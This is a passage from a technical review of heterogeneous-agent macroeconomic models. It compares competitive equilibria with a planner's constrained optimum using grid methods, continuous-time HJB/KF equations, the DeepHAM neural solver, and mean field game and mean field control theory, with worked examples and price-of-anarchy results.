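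$$u'(c) = \beta\,\big(\Omega_1 + 2\,\Omega_2\, y + 3\,\Omega_3\, y^2\big),$$

unless it is at its borrowing limit. The right-hand side is what one more unit of this household's saving is worth to society, and it depends on how much the household already saves. The program simulates 10,000 households for 3,000 periods, re-estimates the function from the results, and repeats until the function settles.

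Dávila and colleagues try four versions of the function for Aiyagari's calibration. Average capital after 200 years ranges from 6.77 to 9.71 across them, but after 2,000 years it ranges only from 10.28 to 10.35. The long-run level therefore looks reliable, but the speed of the transition does not.

### Two differential equations

Nuño and Moll solve the planner's problem in continuous time, where households decide at every instant and not once a year. This turns the household's problem and the distribution into two differential equations. Write $z$ for a household's productivity, $\rho$ for its discount rate and $s = wz + ra - c$ for its saving. In a steady state, the household's value $V(a,z)$ satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation,

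$$\rho V = \max_c \; u(c) + s\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial a} + \mathcal{L}V,$$

where $\mathcal{L}V$ is the expected change in value from random changes in productivity. The equation resembles the one for pricing a share. On the left is the return that the household requires on its position in life, and on the right are a dividend, today's utility, and the expected capital gain as wealth and productivity change. The best choice of consumption sets $u'(c)$ equal to $\partial V/\partial a$, the value of one more unit of wealth.

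The second equation, the Kolmogorov forward (KF) equation, keeps count of the population. Let $g(a,z)$ be the density of households at each combination of wealth and productivity. In a steady state, arrivals and departures cancel everywhere:

$$0 = -\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big(s\,g\big) + \mathcal{L}^{*}g.$$

The first term counts households that arrive or leave because they save or spend down their wealth. The second counts those whose productivity changes.

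Once a program has solved the HJB equation, the KF equation takes only a few more lines of code, because both use the same table of movements. The unemployment economy of the previous section shows why. In one year, an unemployed person stays unemployed with probability 0.62 and finds a job with probability 0.38, while an employed person loses the job with probability 0.02 and keeps it with probability 0.98:

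| | Unemployed next year | Employed next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed now | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Employed now | 0.02 | 0.98 |

We value being unemployed by reading along the first row and averaging the two possible futures. We find next year's unemployment rate by reading down the first column and adding up everyone who ends up unemployed. If the rate $q$ is constant, then $q = 0.62q + 0.02(1-q)$, which gives 5 percent. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns gives its transpose, and Achdou and colleagues describe the KF equation as the transpose problem of the HJB equation.

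Nuño and Moll use a grid of 300 wealth levels and 40 productivity levels, so their table has 12,000 rows and 12,000 columns. But over a very short time a household can move only to a neighbouring grid point, so each row has at most five nonzero entries, and standard software solves such systems quickly. To measure the slope of $V$, the program compares $V$ at each grid point with $V$ at the next higher wealth level if the household is saving, and at the next lower one if it is running down its wealth. The borrowing limit matters only at the edge of the grid, and the condition for consumption holds exactly everywhere else, whereas a discrete-time program has to check at each point whether the limit binds.

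To follow an economy that is not in a steady state, Achdou and colleagues guess a path of prices, solve the HJB equation along it, use the resulting choices to move the distribution forward, and revise the path. Mathematicians call this pair of equations a mean field game, the equilibrium problem for a very large population in which each agent takes the population's behaviour as given. *A semi-Lagrangian method for solving state constraint Mean Field Games in Macroeconomics* (2025) proposes another numerical scheme for the household's equation and proves that the scheme converges to the true solution.

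### The planner's problem as an altered equilibrium

Nuño and Moll's planner chooses consumption for every combination of wealth and productivity, subject to two constraints. The distribution must move as the KF equation prescribes, and $K$ must equal average wealth. Nuño and Moll attach a multiplier to each constraint, which measures how much welfare would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. They write $j(a,z)$ for the multiplier on the KF equation and $\lambda$ for the one on capital. At an optimum, no small change in the distribution, in consumption or in $K$ can raise welfare, and this gives three conditions. The one for the distribution is

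$$\rho j = \max_c \; u(c) + \lambda\,(a-K) + s\,\frac{\partial j}{\partial a} + \mathcal{L}j.$$

This is the household's HJB equation with one extra term, $\lambda(a-K)$. The condition for consumption is the same as the household's, with $j$ in place of $V$. The KF equation and the link between capital and prices are also unchanged. The planner's solution therefore has the form of a competitive equilibrium among households that receive an additional $\lambda(a-K)$ of utility. Nuño and Moll call this an auxiliary competitive equilibrium.

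The third condition, for $K$, gives the size of the multiplier. With Cobb-Douglas production and average productivity of one,

$$\lambda = -(1-\alpha)(r+\delta)\int u'(c)\left[\frac{a}{K} - z\right] g\;da\,dz.$$

This is $\Delta$ without the one-year discounting, because $K F_{KK}$ equals $-(1-\alpha)(r+\delta)$ for this production function. The two always have the same sign.

$V$ is a household's private value, the utility it can expect for itself, and $j$ is its marginal social value, the amount total welfare would change if there were one more household in that position. Under the planner's rule, $j$ equals the household's own expected utility plus the expected discounted sum of all its future $\lambda(a-K)$. If $\lambda$ is positive, a household with above-average wealth is worth more to society than to itself, because its capital raises other people's wages, while one with below-average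 wealth is worth less. The extra terms sum to zero across the population, so they change what each household has reason to do without directly adding to total utility.

The proposition also covers several shared quantities, each with its own multiplier and extra term. To find a multiplier, the planner calculates how a small change in the shared quantity would move each agent's situation, multiplies that movement by its social value, and adds up the results over the population. The shared quantities must be averages over the population. In Nuño and Moll's version, they affect agents only by changing how their situations develop, and do not enter anyone's utility directly.

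The algorithm for the planner's problem adds one loop to the equilibrium algorithm. For a given $\lambda$, the program guesses $K$, solves the altered HJB equation and then the KF equation, and adjusts $K$ until it equals average wealth. It then computes a new $\lambda$ from the formula, moves the current $\lambda$ part of the way towards it, and repeats. Nuño and Moll start from $\lambda = 0$, so the first pass computes the competitive equilibrium. They don't prove that the whole procedure converges, although there are convergence proofs for the method they use to solve the HJB equation.

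### An economy with random lifetimes

Their main example is the economy from the previous section, in which 2 percent of people die each year. People buy annuities from an insurer, which pays them 2 percent of their wealth each year while they live and takes their assets when they die.

| | Market | Constrained optimum | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5.04 | 13.82 | 5.57 |
| Output | 1.79 | 2.57 | 1.86 |
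| Average consumption | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Wage | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.19 |
| Interest rate | 4.79% | −1.29% | 4.00% |
| Welfare gain over the market | | 15.13% | 15.41% |

The welfare gains are again percentages of consumption in the market.

Here the market has less capital than the first best, whereas with infinite lives it had more. People still save more because they lack insurance, but newborns who start with nothing lower total wealth, and in this calibration the second effect is stronger. The market interest rate can exceed the discount rate of 4 percent because death cuts short the accumulation that would otherwise make total saving infinite.

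Under the planner, consumption is 1.506 for most combinations of wealth and productivity. It is lower only for unproductive households near the borrowing limit, who live much as they do in the market. In the first best, everyone consumes 1.41. The planner's 1.506 is the ceiling on consumption from the previous section. In continuous time, the ceiling satisfies $(\rho - r)\,u'(c) = \lambda$, where marginal utility is again $1/c^2$. With $\lambda = 0.0233$ and $\rho - r = 0.0529$, this gives $c = \sqrt{0.0529/0.0233}$, or about 1.51.

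The same condition explains why the planner makes rich households hold capital at a negative interest rate. Each unit they hold loses them 1.29 percent a year, not counting annuity payments. But it benefits others by $\lambda$, which is worth 5.29 percent a year measured in the rich household's own consumption. The two add up to a social return of 4 percent, which equals the discount rate.

The third digits of these results may not be reliable. Output of 2.57 less the 8 percent of capital that wears out leaves about 1.46 for consumption, not the reported 1.45. One possible reason is that the wealth grid ends at 100, which is 20 times average wealth in the market but only 7 times average wealth under the planner. However, Nuño and Moll report that changing the grid's size makes little difference. An error of nearly 1 percent in consumption would exceed the gap between the two welfare gains.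 The gains are clearly close, but the numbers alone don't establish which is larger.

### Two solutions, only one of them optimal

The $\lambda$ in this example is one of two that satisfy the planner's conditions. Nuño and Moll define a function $T$ that takes a guess for $\lambda$, solves the altered equilibrium, and returns the $\lambda$ that the formula gives. A solution is a fixed point, where $T\lambda = \lambda$. They find two, at 0.0078 and 0.0233, and no others in a wider search. Their welfare comparison shows that 0.0078 is only a local maximum and 0.0233 is the global maximum.

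This can happen because the planner's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. They require only that no small change would raise welfare, which is also true at a local maximum that isn't the best overall. An individual household's problem has only one maximum, because at given prices its budget is linear and its utility is concave. The planner's choices move prices, so the interest a household receives is the product of two things the planner influences, the household's wealth and the interest rate. Total welfare therefore need not be concave in the saving rule and can have several local maxima. The conditions also don't guarantee that an optimum exists.

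When the planner's conditions have several solutions, only the one with the highest welfare solves the planner's problem, so a program has to find them all and compare their welfare. This differs from having several competitive equilibria, each of which is a state the economy could end up in.

The algorithm above may well find the wrong solution. If saving is too low in the market equilibrium, $T$ is positive at $\lambda = 0$. If $T$ is also continuous and crosses the line $T\lambda = \lambda$ exactly twice, it must cross from above at the smaller solution and from below at the larger. Small steps towards $T\lambda$ then lead to the smaller solution and away from the larger one. A program that starts at zero would settle at 0.0078 and report that it had converged. It is safer to compute $T$ over a range of $\lambda$ values, as Nuño and Moll did.

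The planner's objective includes the years of transition, but Nuño and Moll's algorithm computes only steady states. Comparing the solutions' steady-state welfare therefore cannot show which one is better for people who start from the market outcome.

### Testing an equilibrium without solving the planner's problem

Nuño and Moll give a quick test of whether the competitive equilibrium is already optimal for a utilitarian planner. The test puts the equilibrium value function $V$ into the formula for $\lambda$ in place of $j$ and checks whether the result is zero. In the Aiyagari economy this takes one sum over the grid, since $\partial V/\partial a$ is the marginal utility of consumption. The same calculation is the first update of $\lambda$ in the planner's algorithm. In the two-period worked example, the corresponding step is to evaluate $\Delta$ at the market's capital stock of 8/23. The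 result is −0.096, so the market equilibrium is not optimal and a small cut in saving would improve on it.

A nonzero multiplier shows that the equilibrium is not optimal, and its sign shows which way to change saving at first, but not by how much. A multiplier of zero is weaker evidence of optimality than Nuño and Moll's corollary suggests. It means that the equilibrium satisfies the planner's conditions, but a better solution to the same conditions may exist, as the random-lifetimes example shows.

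In some models we can apply the test without computing anything. Nuño and Moll's second example is a labour market in which workers look for better jobs and gradually learn how well they suit their current one. If workers know what each employer offers and choose where to apply, no economy-wide quantity links one worker's problem to another's, so there is no multiplier to compute and the equilibrium is efficient. Menzio and Shi had already shown this by other means. If workers instead search at random, they all face the same ratio of vacancies to searchers, and the best ratio depends on how well the whole workforce is currently matched. Nuño and Moll derive a formula for the best ratio, which economists can compare with the job-finding rate a given model assumes.

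## Solving the two problems with neural networks and simulation

Grid methods work poorly when booms and recessions keep changing the distribution of wealth, and nobody had used them to solve the planner's problem in full for such an economy. *DeepHAM*, which Jiequn Han, Yucheng Yang and Weinan E introduced in 2021 and have since revised, was the first method to solve it. It simulates an economy many times, measures how well the households do, and adjusts their behaviour to improve the result. It reaches either the competitive equilibrium or the constrained optimum, depending on whose result it measures.

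### Fifty households and a learned summary

The artificial economy usually contains 50 households, which all follow the same rule for how much to consume. The rule is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Its inputs are the household's own wealth and earnings, the state of the business cycle, and a summary of the wealth distribution. Its output is the share of available resources that the household consumes. Because this share is always between 0 and 1, no household can break its borrowing limit.

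Krusell and Smith used average wealth as the summary. DeepHAM uses a "generalised moment",

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(a_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of households and $q$ is a second, smaller neural network. If $q(a) = a$, then $Q$ is just average wealth. But the program doesn't fix $q$ in advance. It adjusts the parameters of $q$ together with those of the consumption rule, so that $Q$ comes to carry the information about the distribution that helps most with decisions.

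Han and colleagues measure accuracy by how far a solution is from satisfying the household's Bellman equation, which defines $v$. In the Krusell-Smith economy, the average error is 0.0253 for the original method and 0.0153 for DeepHAM with one generalised moment. A second moment hardly helps. They also tried giving the network the wealth of all 50 households separately. The best version had 51,201 parameters in the consumption rule instead of 938 and took nearly three times as long to train. Its error was still larger, at 0.0225.

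The program finds a concave $q$ for this economy, so an extra unit of wealth adds more to $Q$ if a poor household owns it. Moving wealth from the richest to the poorest therefore raises $Q$, although average wealth stays the same. According to Han and colleagues, this immediately hurts households in the middle, who neither pay nor receive anything. Total saving will be higher in future, so wages will rise and the return on capital will fall, and they calculate that a household with average wealth loses more on its capital than it gains on its wage. But the calculation divides by total labour where it should multiply. With constant returns to scale, the loss and the gain are equal for a household with average wealth and average labour. The harm to households in the middle is more likely to come from risk, as in the two-period economy, because the change shifts their income from safe capital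 to uncertain wages.

### Two training objectives

Training proceeds in rounds of three steps, and most of the work is the same for both problems:

| Step | Competitive equilibrium | Constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the economy under the current rule until the distribution settles | Same | Same |
| Train a value network on simulated histories | It estimates one household's expected lifetime utility | It estimates the expected welfare of the whole population |
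| Improve the consumption rule | One household changes its rule to raise its own utility while the other 49 keep theirs, and then all adopt the new rule | All 50 households change the rule together to raise total welfare |

The method in the middle column is called fictitious play, which game theorists have used since the 1950s. In the right-hand column, total welfare can be the utilitarian sum or any other formula that the program can compute and differentiate.

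For the third step of the planner's problem, the program starts from 384 simulated economies and follows each for 50 years. It adds up discounted utility over those years and uses the value network to estimate the utility after them, which counts for only about a quarter of a percent at this economy's discount factor. It then works backwards through the whole simulation to compute the gradient, which is how much the total would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the total. It takes 400 steps per round, for 20 rounds.

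The two versions of the algorithm differ in only two lines, which set the objectives for the value network and the consumption rule. Han and colleagues changed even less when they solved the planner's problem. They trained the value network on individual households, as for the equilibrium, and averaged its estimates over the population to get total welfare.

### The two gradients in the saving example

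In the two-period example with identical households, the rule is a single number, the amount $K$ that everybody saves. For the equilibrium, the program lets one household change its saving while the others stay at $K$, so the wage and the return on capital stay where they are. The gradient of that household's expected utility is

$$-\frac{1}{1-K} + \frac{8}{15K}.$$

For the planner, everybody's saving changes at once and prices change with it. The gradient becomes

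$$-\frac{1}{1-K} + \frac{1}{2K}.$$

The difference between them is $-1/(30K)$, which is the planner's extra term $\Delta$. The program doesn't need a formula for $\Delta$, because the derivative of total welfare already includes the effect of saving on prices.

| Everybody saves | Equilibrium gradient | Planner's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | +0.800 | +0.667 |
| 0.333 | +0.100 | 0 |
| 0.340 | +0.053 | −0.045 |
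| 0.348 | 0 | −0.096 |

If both programs start at 0.25, both raise saving at first. The planner's program stops at one third, while the equilibrium program continues to 0.348. Between these two values, each small increase looks like an improvement to the household that tries it, but leaves everyone worse off once all households copy it. At 0.34, for example, the two gradients have opposite signs.

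The equilibrium column assumes that one household can't affect prices. But in an economy of 50, when one household changes its saving, the average moves by a fiftieth of that change. As DeepHAM states the problem, the household takes this into account, so its gradient includes a fiftieth of $\Delta$. In the example, the program would settle at 0.3475 instead of 0.3478, which is 2 percent of the way to the planner's answer. The error is small here, and it shrinks as the number of households grows.

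### The planner's answer with booms and recessions

Han and colleagues first solve the high-dispersion economy, whose optimum Dávila and colleagues had already found on a grid, and then add aggregate shocks.

| | Market, no aggregate shocks | Optimum, no aggregate shocks | Market, with shocks | Optimum, with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30.6 | 119.7 | 34.3 | 95.8 |
| Interest rate | 4.10% | −2.94% | 4.68% | −1.43% |
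| Gini index of wealth | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Gini index of consumption | 0.615 | 0.386 | 0.578 | 0.388 |

In the DeepHAM solution without aggregate shocks, the planner holds 3.91 times as much capital as the market. The grid solution gave 3.90, and the interest rates agree too. Because the two programs have very little in common, this agreement is the best evidence that the planner's version of DeepHAM works. Consumption is far more equal under the planner than in the market, while the Gini index of wealth hardly changes.

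The version with aggregate shocks had no earlier solution to compare with. Productivity is 5 percent above normal in booms and 5 percent below in recessions, and each phase lasts eight years on average. With these shocks, the planner raises capital by a factor of only 2.79. Han and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to extra precautionary saving by the poor, which makes them less dependent on wages. The simulated saving rules and income shares are consistent with this explanation.

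However, the two economies differ in more than aggregate risk. In the economy without aggregate shocks, people with the lowest earnings have a 0.8 percent chance each year of moving up. With shocks, the chance is 2 percent in a boom and 35 percent in a recession, while a middle earner has a 98 percent chance of falling to the bottom in a recession year. The long-run average shares of low, middle and high earners are the same in both economies, but with shocks, low earnings no longer last for most of a lifetime. People who have recently earned more, or who expect to lose what they earn now, have both the means and a reason to save. Some of the drop from 3.91 to 2.79 may therefore come from this greater movement between earnings levels and have little to do with aggregate shocks themselves.

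The published figures for recessions are also inconsistent. Given the capital, productivity and labour that Han and colleagues list, output in the market should be about 7.6 in recessions, but their table has 10.4. Aggregate shocks plausibly reduce the planner's need for extra capital, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Fifty households are also rather few for this economy. Without aggregate shocks, about 6 percent of people are in the top earnings state, or three households out of 50, and by chance there will be none about one year in twenty. Han and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 households to compute the equilibrium of a different economy, where top earners are rarer still, so that somebody would always be in the top state. Computing time grew only in proportion to the number of households. They solved the planner's problem in this economy with 50, and the agreement with the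 grid solution suggests that this was enough without aggregate shocks. With shocks, top earners become scarcer in recessions, and there is no grid solution to confirm the result.

### Whether one problem is as easy as the other

*DeepHAM* concludes that the planner's problem is as easy to solve as the equilibrium. This is true of the programming, since only the objectives change. The evidence on computing time is less direct. In the 2025 revision, the planner's problem takes 27 minutes without aggregate shocks and 40 minutes with them, compared with more than 15 hours for the older grid method. But DeepHAM ran on a graphics processor, which suits neural networks, and the grid method ran on an ordinary one. On an ordinary processor, DeepHAM needs about 2 hours and 16 minutes, so the method itself is about seven times faster and the graphics processor speeds it up by another factor of five.

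These figures compare two ways of solving the planner's problem, so they don't show whether it takes longer to solve than the equilibrium. Han and colleagues don't report how long DeepHAM takes to find the equilibrium of the same economy, only of others, such as 1 hour and 13 minutes for the Krusell-Smith economy. Nothing in the algorithm suggests that the planner's version should be much slower.

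I would put more weight on how we know that the answer is right.

The biggest difference between the two problems is that the planner's problem can have more than one local maximum. Han and colleagues usually find two when they solve it, and keep the one with higher welfare. Nuño and Moll also found two solutions in their continuous-time economy, so the second maximum probably comes from the planner's problem itself and not from the neural networks. A run that ends at the worse maximum looks like a success, because the gradient is zero and welfare has stopped rising. Another run from a different starting point may find the better one, but no number of runs can prove that there isn't a third.

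An equilibrium is easier to check. We can simulate the prices that a rule produces and then work out the best that a single household could do at those prices. If the household can't gain by departing from the rule, the rule is an equilibrium. The Bellman error is a version of this test. In each simulated situation, the program searches over one number, the household's consumption, to find the best level. The household's problem at given prices also has only one maximum, so if it can't gain from a small change, it can't gain from a large one.

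For the planner, the same test would require searching over the consumption of all 50 households at once, with prices responding to every combination. That search can also have several maxima, so the test is about as hard as the original problem. Welfare at the first best is an upper bound, because a constrained planner can't do better than one who can also make transfers. A rule that comes close to this bound is therefore close to the constrained optimum in welfare. In the two-period example, though, the first best is too far above both the constrained optimum and the market outcome for the bound to help distinguish them.

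The planner's problem is in one way easier than the equilibrium problem, because a simulation can estimate total welfare under any rule. We can therefore always rank two candidate rules, and estimated welfare should keep rising during training. Fictitious play has no such measure of progress, and in the saving example everybody's utility falls during the last part of the search. Someone who only wants to improve on the present rule also doesn't need to prove that the new rule is the best.

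### Newer solvers

Many other neural solvers train a network until the errors in the equilibrium conditions, such as the Euler equation and market clearing, are close to zero. They don't maximise an objective directly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* compares two methods of this kind with DeepHAM and recommends DeepHAM for constrained efficiency and policy design. This recommendation makes sense because an error-minimising method would need $\Delta$ in its conditions to solve the planner's problem, and could then converge to any solution of them, including the worse of two local maxima or even a minimum. DeepHAM can also stop at the worse maximum, but it doesn't need the conditions and it searches for higher values of the planner's objective.

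DeepHAM works only when prices have an explicit, differentiable formula. The Aiyagari economy has such a formula because the wage and the interest rate follow directly from the capital stock, but Huggett's economy does not, since its interest rate is whatever makes total net saving zero. *Global Solutions to Master Equations for Continuous Time Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models* (2024), which computes equilibria with aggregate shocks, also assumes an explicit solution for prices.

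*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no such formula. Reinforcement learning means improving behaviour through simulated or real experience, without a full description of the environment. The method is "structural" because households already know their own budgets and the odds of their own earnings, and have to learn only how prices move. Households see current prices but not the distribution of wealth, so their decision rule is small enough to store in a table, without a neural network. For the Huggett economy, the table has 360,000 entries, one for each combination of 200 wealth levels, 3 income levels, 20 interest rates and 30 levels of aggregate productivity.

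The table also solves the problem of prices. It lists how much each household would save at each of the 20 interest rates. The program adds up these amounts across the population and finds the rate at which total saving is zero. According to Yang and colleagues, a comparison of solution methods published in 2010 was originally meant to include the Huggett economy with aggregate shocks, but the organisers dropped it when no team could solve it. The new method solves it in 75 seconds. It takes 57 seconds to solve the Krusell-Smith economy and 200 seconds to solve one with sticky prices, in which firms also have to look ahead.

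The method is faster but finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which households' forecasts fit the prices they observe but leave out anything else they could have learned from the distribution. This seems to matter little in the economies tested so far. In the Krusell-Smith economy, total consumption and capital follow almost the same paths as under DeepHAM, and in the Huggett economy, letting households remember last year's interest rate barely changes what they do. The March 2026 version by Yang and colleagues cites a companion paper by Wibault and others that extends the method to full price histories.

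The method described so far finds the competitive equilibrium. The program contains an instruction, called a stop-gradient, that makes it treat prices as constants when it computes the gradient. In the saving example, this gives exactly the equilibrium column of the table, without the fiftieth of $\Delta$ that remains in an economy of 50. Since all households share one rule, deleting the instruction would add the price effects to the gradient and move it towards the planner's. Yang and colleagues don't try this, and it would not be enough to find the constrained optimum. Their training objective gives equal weight to every combination of wealth and income in the table, including levels of wealth that almost nobody reaches. This doesn't change a household's best rule, which is the same from any starting point, but in a planner's objective the weights would determine whose welfare counts, so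 they would have to match the actual population. Even with the right weights, the rule would be able to respond only to current prices, and the search could still end at the wrong maximum. DeepHAM is the only solver described here that has computed the constrained optimum.

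## Equilibrium and social optimum in any large population

A gap between equilibrium and optimum can arise in any large population whose members affect one another, whether through prices, as savers do, or directly, as drivers on a crowded road do. Mathematicians study the general case as a pair of problems. The mean field game is the equilibrium problem, and mean field control is the planner's problem for the same population, in which the planner chooses one rule for everyone to maximize the average benefit. The Aiyagari economy is one example of this pair.

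### One cost function, two problems

Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, build both problems from the same parts. Each agent has a state $X_t$, which could be its wealth, its position or its workload, and pushes it up or down at a rate $\alpha_t$. Luck also moves the state:

$$dX_t = \alpha_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is random and independent across agents. An agent that follows the rule $\alpha$ while the population has the distribution $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ can expect the cost

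$$J(\alpha;\mu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^T \Big(\tfrac12\alpha_t^2 + f_0(X_t,\mu_t)\Big)dt + g(X_T,\mu_T)\Big].$$

The three parts are the cost of effort, a running cost $f_0$ and a final cost $g$. Since $J$ is a cost, lower is better.

In the mean field game, we look for a rule $\hat\alpha$ and a path of distributions $\hat\mu$ that fit together. The rule must minimise $J(\alpha;\hat\mu)$ with $\hat\mu$ held fixed, and $\hat\mu$ must be what results when everybody follows $\hat\alpha$. In mean field control, we minimise $J(\alpha;\mu^\alpha)$, where $\mu^\alpha$ is the distribution that results when everybody follows $\alpha$. The population now moves with every change in the rule. Schematically, the chain rule gives

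$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}J(\alpha;\mu^\alpha) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu}\,\frac{d\mu^\alpha}{d\alpha}.$$

At an equilibrium, only $\partial J/\partial\alpha$ must be zero, while at an optimum the whole sum must be zero. The last term of the sum generalizes the planner's extra term.

To write it out, let $Y_t$ be the marginal cost of a slightly higher state, so that the best action is $\alpha_t = -Y_t$. Apart from random movements, $Y_t$ falls in equilibrium at the rate $\partial_x f_0(X_t,\mu_t)$, the marginal running cost to the agent itself. Under the planner it falls at the rate

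$$\partial_x f_0(X_t,\mu_t) + \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[\partial_\mu f_0(\tilde X_t,\mu_t)(X_t)\big].$$

The added expectation is the average change in the cost of another agent, drawn at random with state $\tilde X_t$, when the agents at $X_t$ move up a little. The final cost $g$ gets a term of the same kind.

In the Aiyagari economy, the population enters people's budgets but not their utility functions. The derivative with respect to the population is therefore that of the budget, weighted by marginal utility, which is why $F_{KK}$ and $u'(c)$ appear in $\Delta$.

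### A shared backlog

Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues include a small model that we can solve by hand. The running cost is $\tfrac12 X_t^2$ and the final cost is $\tfrac12(X_T - s\,\bar x_T)^2$, where $\bar x_T$ is the population average and $s$ is a constant. We set $s=-1$, $T=1$ and $\sigma=1$, and everybody starts in state 1.

We can read this as a working day on a shared system. Each agent starts with a backlog of one unit, new work arrives at random, and a negative backlog means the agent is ahead of schedule. Working and carrying a backlog are both penalized. At the end of the day the agent incurs a further penalty of $\tfrac12(X_T+\bar x_T)^2$, so its leftover work is penalized more when the others have left a lot too. The externality is technological because agents affect one another directly.

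One more unit of leftover work costs the agent itself $X_T+\bar x_T$. It also raises the average, and the derivative term for the final cost comes to $2\bar x_T$. Averaged over the population, agents in equilibrium therefore respond to a marginal cost of $2\bar x_T$, while the planner counts $4\bar x_T$. Solving the equations gives

$$\bar x_T = \frac{1}{\cosh 1 + k\,\sinh 1},$$

with $k=2$ in equilibrium and $k=4$ at the optimum. Agents left to themselves finish with an average backlog of 0.257, and the planner would have them finish with 0.160. The cost per agent is 1.1132 in equilibrium and 1.0884 at the optimum. (The paper also has a formula for the equilibrium average that contains the factor $1-qT$, with $q$ for $s$. It doesn't follow from the model's equations, but a later formula in the paper does, and it agrees with the one above.)

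### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost a planner can achieve. In the backlog example it is 1.1132/1.0884, or about 1.023. The ratio depends on which costs we count. Random arrivals add 0.5 to both figures whatever anyone does, and excluding it raises the ratio to 1.042. A price of anarchy close to one can therefore mean that selfish behaviour does little harm, or only that most of the cost is beyond anyone's control.

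The concept comes from the study of traffic routing. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, extend it to large populations and compute it for linear-quadratic games, where states change linearly and costs are quadratic. In their model,

$$dX_t = \big(b_1X_t + \bar b_1\bar x_t + b_2\alpha_t + \bar b_2\bar\alpha_t\big)dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where bars on $x$ and $\alpha$ mark population averages. The others can thus affect an agent through their average state or their average action. The running cost is half of

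$$q X_t^2 + \bar q\,(X_t - s\bar x_t)^2 + r\alpha_t^2 + \bar r\,(\alpha_t-\bar s\bar\alpha_t)^2,$$

and the final cost has the same form without the actions. The coefficients are constant and non-negative.

In these games, each agent responds to its own distance from the average in exactly the same way in equilibrium and at the optimum. Only the movement of the average differs. The excess cost of the equilibrium is

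$$\frac{B}{2}\int_0^T (u_t-w_t)^2\,\bar x_t^2\,dt, \qquad B = \frac{(b_2+\bar b_2)^2}{r+\bar r(1-\bar s)^2},$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the equilibrium average. $Bu_t$ is the rate at which agents' efforts shrink the average state in equilibrium, and $Bw_t$ is the rate the planner would choose. Because the gap enters as a square, a small error in behaviour causes a very small loss.

There is no loss if $u_t=w_t$ throughout, or if the average state starts at zero, since both rules then leave it there. Carmona, Graves and Tan turn the requirement $u_t=w_t$ into a condition on the coefficients. It is simplest when agents affect one another only through costs that depend on the average state. The price of anarchy is then one if and only if

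$$\bar q\,s\,(1-s) = 0$$

and the same holds for the coefficients of the final cost. If $\bar q$ or $s$ is zero, nobody cares about the average. If $s=1$, agents want to be close to the average, as in a flock. Moving the average then hurts the agents on one side of it as much as it helps those on the other side, so the effects on others cancel. Price effects cancel in the same way when a unit of income is worth the same to everybody.

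If the average state also enters the dynamics, so that $\bar b_1>0$, the equilibrium avoids a loss only by coincidence. The final-cost coefficients must match as before, and $u_t$ and $w_t$ must both equal some constant $D$ with $\bar b_1 D = \bar q s(1-s)$. At every moment, the harm an agent does by pushing up everyone else's state (the left side) must equal the good it does by lowering their costs (the right side).

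Stronger interaction can increase or reduce the efficiency loss. As $\bar b_1$ grows without limit, so does the price of anarchy, because agents ignore an effect that comes to dominate everyone's situation. But as $\bar b_2$ grows, the price of anarchy goes to one, because others' actions become so powerful that even weak selfish efforts add up to enough. It also goes to one as the cost of effort $r$ grows, since hardly anyone acts in either the equilibrium or the social optimum.

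### Costs that turn the optimum into an equilibrium

If agents ignore their effect on others, we can add it to their costs. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues replace $f_0$ with

$$f_\theta(x,\mu) = f_0(x,\mu) + \theta\;\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\frac{\delta f_0}{\delta m}(\tilde X,\mu)(x)\Big],$$

and change the final cost in the same way. The new expectation is the effect on everyone else of having slightly more of the population at $x$. Its slope in $x$ is the derivative term that separates the planner from the individual. With $\theta=1$, agents who still care only about their own costs therefore behave as the planner would want.

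In the backlog example, the added cost is $2\bar x_T(X_T-\bar x_T)$, where agents treat $\bar x_T$ as a fixed number. At the optimum, this term raises an agent's cost by 0.320 for each unit of leftover work above the average and lowers it by the same amount for each unit below. It has the same form as Nuño and Moll's $\lambda(a-K)$ and also sums to zero across the population.

The result requires the planner's first-order conditions to have only one solution. If they have several, each is an equilibrium of the altered game, including those that aren't optimal. The economy with random lifetimes had two, so this is a practical concern.

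Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues also construct a different change in costs, under which each agent's expected remaining cost always equals what it would have been under the planner. But the agents generally don't behave as the planner would want, so we can't tell from their costs alone whether they are following the optimal rule.

Values of $\theta$ between zero and one give interpolated games. Each agent then minimises

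$$(1-\theta)\,J(\alpha;\mu) + \theta\,J(\alpha;\mu^\alpha),$$

a mixture of the private and the social problem. One way to picture this is a population made up of many large groups. Members of a group adopt a common rule, and their costs depend partly on their own group and partly on the whole population. Another is a regulator who raises $\theta$ step by step and lets agents settle into a new equilibrium each time. If agents dislike crowding, in the sense that being where the others are costs more, the social cost never rises along the way. Under additional convexity conditions the equilibrium also changes smoothly, so agents face no sudden jumps.

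The regulator may not need to impose the full charge. In the backlog example, half the charge ($\theta=\tfrac12$) gives an average leftover of 0.197 and a cost per agent of 1.0920. This achieves 85 percent of the possible gain, because the social cost is flat near its minimum.

### What a single defector gains

Suppose instead that nobody changes the costs, and a planner tells everyone to follow the optimal rule. In the backlog example, an agent that expects the others to comply would do best to leave 0.299 units of work unfinished on average, rather than the 0.160 set by the rule. Doing so lowers the agent's cost from 1.0884 to 1.0662. It would leave more than the 0.257 units that agents leave in equilibrium, because unfinished work adds less to an agent's cost when the others leave less.

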